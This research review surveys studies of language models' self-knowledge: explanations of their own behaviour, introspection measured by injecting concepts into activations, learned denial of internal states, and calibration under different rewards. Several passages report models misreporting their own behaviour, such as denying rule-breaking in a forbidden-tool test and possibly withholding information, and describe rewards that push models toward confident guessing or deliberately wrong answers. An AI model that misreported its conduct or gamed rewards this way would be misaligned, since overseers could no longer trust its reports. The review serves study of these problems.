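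For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A comment explaining what the parameters did hardly helped. An accurate explanation of the mistake would therefore mention the parameter names.

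Karvonen and colleagues tested models' knowledge of such causes by planting hints. In one test, a user gave an opinion on whether someone in a forum post had behaved badly, then asked the model to judge. In another, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The researchers collected equal numbers of cases where the hint had changed the model's answer and cases where it had made little difference. They then asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts and answered the same question as an outsider.

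| Model tested | Hint | Model said yes when the hint mattered | Model said yes when it did not | Opus said yes when the hint mattered | Opus said yes when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam cue | 99% | 99% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 0% | 0% | 32% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cue | 19% | 1% | 62% | 3% |

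The smaller Qwen model answered yes almost every time and the larger one nearly always answered no, so in three of the four rows their answers carry no information about whether the hint mattered. Opus, the outsider, did better in every row, but it is a stronger model, so its lead could reflect better general reasoning about hints.

Open-ended questions produced a different error. When asked why it had given its answer, Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in only 1 per cent of the cases where that opinion had changed the answer. Yet it predicted every time that removing the opinion would change its answer. Its self-reports evidently depend more on the form of the question than on any record of what influenced it. Opus was no better on the open-ended question, since it cited the user's opinion in every case, including those where the opinion had made no difference.

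An explanation might still be useful if it helped someone predict what the model would do next. Karvonen and colleagues gave five other models a transcript and asked them to predict the effects of edits to the prompt, with and without the original model's explanation. Explanations from the untrained Qwen models did not improve the predictions. The researchers contrast this with a positive result from Mayne and colleagues, whose models explained how they had classified items in structured tables. Explanations may be more informative for such orderly tasks than for the odd behaviours and mistakes that Karvonen's system looks for.

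A model's written reasoning can also leave out the cause of its choice. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and it wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. They note that an earlier study found an advantage with the same two models when it tested only hints. They suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that an advantage may take more training data to appear when the tasks are more varied.

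The causes of a model's behaviour may be hard to find even inside the network. When researchers gave Opus three tools for reading Gemma's activations, it was no better at identifying which edits would change Gemma's behaviour than when it had only the transcript. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, but its descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The activations may not contain the information, or the tools may fail to extract it.

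### How Claude adds two numbers

Mental arithmetic allows a more direct comparison between a model's explanation and the computation behind it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, including its addition of 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total at about 92, and another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

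When asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one the researchers had traced. Other models use equally unfamiliar methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating it.

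Ordinary training would do little to correct Claude's account. Training that checks only the answer rewards 95 however the network reached it. A rater would probably approve of the explanation too, since it is clear and the arithmetic is sound. People have often written down the school method, but nobody could have described Claude's before tracing it. Still, this is a single example, and "How did you get that?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it after a sum often wants a method they can follow, and the school method gives them one.

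### Is the missing incentive to blame?

These results all fit the incentive argument, but they don't show that training caused the errors, because none of the comparisons changed only the incentive. Blandfort and Pawar tested finished assistants and offer their explanation about training as an interpretation. Song and colleagues had base and instruction-tuned versions of several models but used these pairs only as examples of similar models, so their analysis doesn't show whether instruction tuning made self-description better or worse.

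A model may also be unable to report a fact about itself for reasons that have little to do with rewards. If no single run of the network represents how often a model gives in, rewarding accurate answers might not be enough to let the model report that rate. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on their own behavioural records and saw only narrow gains, which would be consistent with this explanation. Song and colleagues note that people's reports about themselves are sometimes unreliable too, so errors of this kind can arise without training for helpfulness.

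Some of the errors may be misreporting. The uniform denials in Blandfort and Pawar's study came from the forbidden-tool test, where measured rates averaged 42 percentage points higher than self-reports. To test whether models would admit more indirectly, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model reports only how many items on a list apply to it, and the researchers compare lists with and without the sensitive item. On four evaluations, the rates estimated this way had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. A prompt in slang that presented the behaviour as normal did better with Llama 4 Maverick, with a correlation of 0.47 on the forbidden-tool test, but it did not work with the other models. Some models may therefore withhold information in some cases, but there is no sign that the denials hide much accurate self-knowledge.

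The demographic comparisons are the best case for separating these explanations. About three quarters of the predictable variation is particular to the individual model, so a model has plenty to know about itself. Yet even with the exact questions in view, models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general (0.26 in both cases). Asking about "you" also did not make the answers more flattering, so ignorance or an inability to report explains the result better than misreporting does. To tell those two apart, researchers would need to check whether a model's activations contain its rates, a test that Blandfort and Pawar propose but did not run.

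## Which training stages add or suppress awareness of internal states?

Comparing copies of one model saved after each training stage is more informative than testing only the finished assistant, which can't show which stage made its self-reports inaccurate. Researchers have made this comparison mainly to test whether a model notices that someone has altered its activations, which is a narrow kind of self-knowledge. Preference training seems to add this ability, but assistants also learn to deny having internal states, which hides part of the ability.

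### How concept injection works

Concept injection gives the experimenter a known fact about the model's internal state to compare with its report. Lindsey's procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. This leaves a list of numbers, *v*, that represents "bread".
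3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. In injection trials, change the activations *h* at that layer to *h* + α*v*, from just before the question until the end of the reply. The strength α is a number such as 2 or 4. In control trials, leave the activations alone.
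5. Have another model grade the reply.

The prompt is the same in both kinds of trial, so the model can't tell them apart by reading it. But an injection tends to make a model talk about the concept, and the model could work out the answer from its own words. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. In one reply that failed this test, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd.

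A model that always answered yes would detect every injection, so a detection rate means little by itself. Researchers subtract the rate of false alarms:

net detection = *P*(yes | injection) − *P*(yes | no injection)

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of injection trials and in 42.3 per cent of control trials, which had no injection, so its answers gave no information about whether there had been one.

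Injections could also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and Claude Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

### What Claude models noticed

Lindsey tested nine production Claude models in 2025, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a concept injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20 per cent of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. These were the two most capable models he tested, but among the other seven, performance did not closely follow capability. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials.

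The models may also need to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

None of the base models he tested scored above zero on net detection, which suggests that later training matters. He also tested "helpful-only" variants of the production models, which were post-trained differently to minimise refusals. Some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only variants did better. Since each pair started from the same pretrained model, post-training must account for the difference. But some helpful-only variants often claimed to detect injections when there were none.

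### The stage at which detection appears

Macar and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to find which training stage adds awareness of internal states. The base model and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning both gave many false alarms. The checkpoint after preference training with DPO was the first to combine moderate detection with almost no false alarms.

The released checkpoints differ in both training data and training method, so the researchers did their own short training runs, each with the same 5,000 preference pairs. All but one started from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint.

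| Model or training run | Net detection (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO on the 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| DPO on the same pairs, starting from the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with the better answer marked at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with the worse answer marked as better | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the better answers only | −13.5 |

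A negative score means the model claimed an injection less often when there was one than when there wasn't. This may be partly because injections make some replies incoherent, and the grader counted incoherent replies as a no.

The model seems to need the contrast between a better and a worse answer. Imitating the better answers did not help, and neither did training on both answers when the labels for which was better were random. Another method that pushes the probabilities of the two answers apart did about as well as DPO, at +14.3.

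The subject of the pairs mattered much less. They covered eight domains, including code, maths, science and safety, and leaving out any one still gave a score between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on one domain at a time gave scores from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual data. The paper is inconsistent about whether each domain is sufficient on its own, and the safety result is weak, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. But code alone gave +8.3 and maths alone gave +7.8. Training a model to prefer one solution to a maths problem over another does not reward it for anything it says about itself, so the ability to detect injections was a side effect.

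Awareness of internal states was a small side effect of DPO. Even after the best standard DPO run, OLMo both noticed and named the concept in only 7 per cent of trials. The effect also depended on how strongly training held the model to its starting point. Raising the setting that controls this from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced net detection from +14.4 to −0.3. In Gemma, the study's best DPO run reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's released assistant. Something else in Google's post-training presumably accounts for most of the difference.

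### What pretraining contributes

Rubin and colleagues found that a base model from the same family, OLMo 3 32B, could usually identify which of nine sentences they had altered. That seems to conflict with these results, but the tasks were different. Rubin and colleagues asked only which sentence had been altered, so the model just had to choose a number from 1 to 9 and could not give a false alarm. In Macar and colleagues' test, the model had to determine whether anything had happened.

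Pretraining may therefore be enough for a model to use traces of a disturbance, while preference training makes it answer no when there isn't one. The evidence for this is indirect, because the two teams also altered different layers. Rubin and colleagues got their best accuracy, 89.6 per cent, by altering the first layer. Accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when they altered the seventh layer at the same relative strength. Macar and colleagues' main OLMo results came from altering a much later layer.

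### How the network detects an injection

Macar and colleagues traced part of the detection process in Gemma to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that researchers extract from the network. The first group, which they call gates, pushes the model towards answering "No". The most important gate is most active when there is no injection. The second group, called evidence carriers, sits in earlier layers. Each evidence carrier responds to disturbances in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model reports an injection instead of giving its default answer.

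To test this account, the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during injection trials, and detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' activity from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The main gate showed this pattern much more weakly in the base model, so post-training seems to have developed the mechanism.

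This mechanism may detect anything unusual, whatever the cause. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. Their reports were sensitive to something unusual in their processing but did not reliably show whether someone had tampered with it.

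It is also unclear why training would produce such a detector, since models never encounter concept injection during training. Lindsey thinks the detector must have developed for some other purpose. Macar and colleagues did not find out how post-training produces it.

### Learned denial

Post-training also hides part of the ability. When Macar and colleagues suppressed Gemma's refusal behaviour, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The starting figure is lower than the 38 per cent mentioned above because these trials used weaker injections. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the average gain at the same strength was negligible.

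The researchers suspected that assistants learn to deny thoughts or internal states, and carry this habit over to questions about injections. To test this, they gave five assistants further preference training on about 1,000 pairs of answers. The better answer in each pair affirmed having internal states, and the worse one gave a stock denial, such as "As an LLM, I don't have...". With weak injections, net detection improved in four of the five models. It improved in all five when the better answer claimed only a functional counterpart to human states. False alarms stayed near zero in both cases.

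Training the models to prefer emotional language sharply increased false alarms, while training them to prefer tentative language had no effect, so the change in content seems to have mattered more than the change in tone.

Nobody checked the stock denial or its replacement against the facts, so the improvement doesn't show that the affirmations are true. But it suggests that when a model learns a general claim about itself in training, that claim can stop it from accurately reporting a particular event. This looks like the wrong-incentive problem from earlier, since the model gives much the same denial when the correct answer is yes.

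A much smaller change also improved the model's reports. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a single list of numbers, which they added to Gemma's activations at one layer. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. They think the addition mainly made the model report more assertively, using a mechanism it already had.

### A signal that weakens in the last layers

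Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can detect injected concepts without reporting them. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it, so any effect on the answer had to come from traces stored earlier. Injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent without a supporting document, but from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt included the document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

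The researchers also used a logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next word. These show roughly what the model would output if processing stopped there. During injection trials, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the drop, none of which they tested:

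- Post-training may penalise claims to unusual abilities.
- Pretraining text may make such claims unlikely, because it seldom depicts AI systems that can introspect.
- Questions about injections may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on "no".

Macar and colleagues' results favour the first explanation, although they come from other models. A more direct test would compare the base and post-trained versions of Qwen under the same procedure. If post-training causes the drop, the base version should not show it.

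Learned denial does not easily explain all the results. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Qwen's accuracy was highest, at 84 per cent, when the prompt contained meaningless filler text and the question was only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer this vaguer question from the concept's ordinary effect on its processing, without detecting an injection. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by as much as 25.8 percentage points, so some of the apparent detection may be general uncertainty.

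Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found similar late suppression in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the models denied detecting anything after an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials. Injection lowered this ratio for ordinary questions whose answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the increase.

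### Noticing an injection without identifying it

In the same study, the two models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. Qwen detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections and correctly named up to 13.9 per cent, depending on the layer. For Llama, the figures were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. These rates exclude incoherent replies. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would still give none in 30 trials about 4 per cent of the time.

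Qwen's wrong guesses suggest that it often had no information about the injected concept. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". If it had partly detected the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related, such as "boat" for "ocean". Gemma shows a similar bias. Macar and colleagues found no false alarms in trials numbered 1 to 10, but calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples.

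Lederman and Mahowald think models name the concept correctly only because the injection pushes them to talk about it. To test this, they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. For one injection layer, correct guesses came after about 43 words on average, and wrong ones after about 12. Continued injection apparently took time to overcome the model's default guess.

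Macar and colleagues likewise found that Gemma uses largely different mechanisms to detect an injected concept and to name it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered information from Qwen's later layers about which concept they had injected, but they accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such information can persist without the model recognising it.

Even the detection rates need some caution, because at many layers Qwen answered yes about as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the better layers, it answered yes in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that some of the detection is genuine, because at these better layers the model answered yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any control question.

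### Self-monitoring that nobody rewarded

The incentive argument assumes that accurate self-reports are unlikely to arise unless training rewards them. The OLMo experiments are a counterexample for one narrow ability. Training on preferences between answers about code or maths made the model's reports of injections more accurate, although no reward depended on those reports.

The argument better explains learned denial, since graders can't check whether a stock answer about internal states is true. Preference training can therefore create one form of self-monitoring while also teaching the model not to report what it detects.

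Noticing a disturbance is very different from describing one's own behaviour. A detector that responds to anything unusual would not show how often an assistant gives in to users, especially since giving in may be normal for it. Models that predict their behaviour poorly, like those in the previous section, could therefore still have some awareness of their internal states.

Researchers could use OLMo's public checkpoints to study both abilities together. They could measure how often each checkpoint gives in to users, ask it to predict that rate, and compare the accuracy of its predictions before and after DPO. If detection of injections improved but the predictions did not, preference training would have helped the model detect unusual internal states without improving its knowledge of its own behaviour.

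## Does rewarding correct answers distort a model's confidence?

A model's ability to estimate when it is likely to be wrong is useful in a way that its ability to detect altered activations is not. Researchers have also measured the first ability more thoroughly, because it is easy to check. Exam questions have answer keys, so researchers can compare the model's confidence in each answer with whether the answer was correct. The same exam measures accuracy, so it would also show whether better calibration came with a loss of performance.

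### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models keep guessing like this because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this scoring, guessing earns more on average than admitting ignorance whenever the model has any chance of being right. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right, for example, earns 0.3 points on average.

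"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing made-up facts.

Reinforcement learning with the same 1-or-0 reward creates the same preference for guessing. This is a wrong incentive, because "I don't know" earns the lowest possible score even when it is an accurate self-report. But if an automatic check scores only the final answer, "30 September, but I'm only 30 per cent sure" earns as much as "30 September", so the reward gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately or inaccurately.

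To make guessing unattractive, Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence above which the model should answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

When *p* = *t*, the expected score for answering is *t* − *t* = 0, the same as for "I don't know". It rises with *p*, so answering is the better choice only when *p* is above *t*. The table shows the expected score for answering at four levels of confidence.

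| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | 30% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise the model has to guess the penalty, and no single model will do best under every penalty. A stated threshold also lets testers measure self-knowledge without asking the model for percentages. They can raise the threshold and check whether the model withholds the answers it would have got wrong. Kalai and colleagues would add stated thresholds to existing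 tests, such as the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, because they expect mainstream tests to outweigh a few new hallucination tests.

### What pretrained models know about their own answers

Pretraining uses a different kind of score, the logarithm of the next token's probability. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving each outcome its true probability. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model's probabilities were too high or too low overall for the texts it considers likely, rescaling them would improve its score, so training should remove most of this error. Pretraining therefore rewards an implicit form of self-knowledge.

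Good calibration doesn't prevent false statements, however. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday might give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, but any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong.

The main early evidence comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all without assistant training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, they used the probability the model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. But changing the format by replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the model tended to avoid that option.

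Each model then answered questions, was shown its answers again, and had to say whether each was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, and reasonably well calibrated when it contained 20. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated more than 50 per cent likely to be true were right far more often than its answers overall. The models had more difficulty judging their own answers than other people's, perhaps because a model tends to rate what it has just written as plausible.

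The researchers also studied whether a model can predict if it will get a given question right, which is a fact about the model rather than about the world. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an extra output on the model to predict, from the question alone, what share were correct. They scored these predictions by how often a question the model could answer got a higher value than one it couldn't, where 0.5 is chance. After training on trivia, the score was 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on completing the last word of a story. The predictions separated easy from hard questions on some new tasks, but they were often badly calibrated there, usually too low.

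A model could make such predictions from a general sense of which questions are hard. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests that some of the knowledge was specific to the model, but the effect was small. The predictions also came from an extra output, rather than from the model stating its confidence in words. The researchers tried the verbal approach, but saw no major gains in early experiments and left it for later work.

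### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and post-training made this calibration much worse. The two versions did about equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so the loss of calibration did not come with better answers to questions of this kind.

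The post-trained model may still have had much of the information about which answers were likely to be right. Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant trained from their own models looked badly calibrated, but that raising its sampling temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities. With two options, this turns 95 per cent into about 76 per cent, and 60 per cent into about 54. It can't add knowledge about particular questions, so the assistant's probabilities must already have distinguished safer answers from riskier ones, but exaggerated the differences. The researchers warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that a temperature change can't fix.

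A later paper, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), links miscalibration to preference training. It compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base version and the one after supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version with DPO, a form of preference training, added. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. According to the paper, this is because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use proper scoring rules, whereas DPO does not. DPO was also the stage that improved OLMo's detection of injected concepts, so it may help one kind of self-knowledge and harm another.

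*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the decline in calibration to developers' practice of optimising for accuracy without measuring calibration. It also cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The answer is the same in both cases, so at least one of the two confidence levels must be wrong.

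All these results concern probabilities inside the network, which users of an assistant rarely see. An assistant's stated confidence can be more or less accurate than those probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Tian and colleagues in which assistants' stated confidence was better calibrated than their internal probabilities.

### Reasoning training

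Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model could not always know the answer. Accuracy rose from 39.7 to 63.0 per cent.

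The trained model stated no higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, was 0.37. It was wrong on 37 per cent of the questions, so it would have got the same results by claiming to be certain every time. On six other tests, reasoning training left accuracy almost unchanged but increased the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

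The probabilities the model gave to the words in its answers still held some information about likely errors that its stated confidence left out. Measured by those probabilities, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for stated confidence. This didn't hold after training on maths, where the probabilities did little better than chance (52 per cent).

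Evidence on abstention points the same way. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether models decline questions they can't answer. Damani and colleagues cite its finding that reasoning training often made models worse at declining. They also cite Mei and colleagues, who found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so when they reason for longer. But Mei and colleagues also found, as did Yoon and colleagues in another study, that reasoning models could improve their calibration by reflecting on their uncertainty. Written reasoning may help a model detect its uncertainty, even if the reward for correct answers doesn't encourage reporting it.

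### A reward for accurate confidence

To reward accurate confidence, Damani and colleagues have the model give both an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is a correctness score, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that score. A right answer with confidence 0.8 earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

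If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is:

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]

The part in square brackets multiplies out to *p* − 2*pq* + *q*². Subtracting it from *p* leaves 2*pq* − *q*², which is the same as:

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term can only lower the reward, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. The model therefore gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating the true probability. Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 if the model states 30 per cent and −0.4 if it claims certainty. For an answer with an 80 per cent chance, the average reward is 0.64 if the model states 80 per cent.

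Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model were scored only on the squared error, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods rewarding calibration alone could encourage this, particularly in larger models.

Some proper scoring rules also can't replace the squared error. The logarithmic score, for example, can penalise an error without limit. If the reward were correctness plus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an answer with an honest confidence of 50 per cent would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

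This reward removes one obstacle in the general incentive argument, which is that graders have no record of the model's behaviour to check its self-description against. To grade confidence, they only need to know whether the answer was right, which they already check.

### What the new reward did to accuracy

The derivation describes the best possible model under this reward, and a model trained in practice may fall short of it. So Damani and colleagues trained copies of the same base model with the two rewards and compared them. The other tasks in the table are six question sets for the models trained on HotpotQA and five for those trained on maths.

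| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy on that task | Calibration error on that task | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | Correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
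| Maths | The same, after a warm-up stage | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

Without the warm-up, the calibration reward changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +2.3 percentage points and greatly reduced the calibration error. But the error on unfamiliar tasks was still large, at 0.21, and on some of these tasks the model still gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

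Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the warm-up version on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This version became the best calibrated of the maths models, but its accuracy on other tasks was 8.7 points below that of the model trained on correctness alone. Damani and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge. The same reward without the warm-up reduced accuracy far less, so the loss seems to come from the fine-tuning rather than from calibration itself.

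The calibration reward also made answers longer. On HotpotQA, the model trained with it wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and used 249 tokens per answer, compared with 92 for the model trained on correctness alone. When the calibration-trained model was told to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09, so most of the benefit remained. Prompting the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the analysis evidently did little good unless training had rewarded accurate confidence.

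It is less clear that the model had privileged access to its chances of success. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the base model to judge whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. This separate model reached a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, close to the self-reporting model's 0.03, and on maths it was better than the self-reporting model at telling right answers from wrong ones. After training on HotpotQA, the self-reporting model did better on unfamiliar tasks, but the two models were judging different sets of answers, so the comparison is inconclusive.

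These experiments used one model with 7 billion parameters, and the results might differ for larger models. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward but has the model express confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for a small loss of accuracy in practice, although a model that maximized the reward would lose none.

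### Acting on confidence without reporting it

A model might state a sensible level of confidence because it has learned how people talk about easy and hard questions. To avoid relying on what models say, Ackerman (*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, 2025; ICLR 2026) adapted animal psychology tests in which the animal can skip a trial when it is unsure.

In the Delegate Game, the model first sees a record of how it and a simulated teammate answered 50 questions, including which of the teammate's answers were right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. Suppose the model can answer 50 questions out of 100 and the teammate gets 60 per cent of any set right. Delegating everything would give 60 right answers. A model that knew exactly which questions it could answer would keep those 50 and delegate the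 rest, for a total of 80.

Ackerman had already tested the 17 models on the same questions, so he could check whether they kept the ones they had answered correctly. But the models might also have decided based on how hard a question looked. He therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after removing the effect of cues such as the topic, the length of the question and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also removed the effect of the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

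Many models showed a statistically significant relationship between earlier success and the decision to answer, but the highest partial correlation in any of the four question sets was 0.3. Earlier success therefore explained at most about 9 per cent of the variation left after accounting for the other cues. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better, and the newest one tested dated from August 2025.

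Past success is an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. Where possible, Ackerman also measured how widely the model had spread its probability over the answer options in the earlier test. This spread predicted delegation better than past success did, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. The models don't have direct access to these final probabilities when they decide, so he infers that they may use a related signal from earlier in their processing, though he didn't look for that signal in their activations.

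The models made poor use of whatever signal they had. Cues about how hard a question looked often predicted their decisions at least as well as their own uncertainty did, and nearly 30 per cent of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Others hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were especially prone to this, and Ackerman suspects post-training is the cause. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

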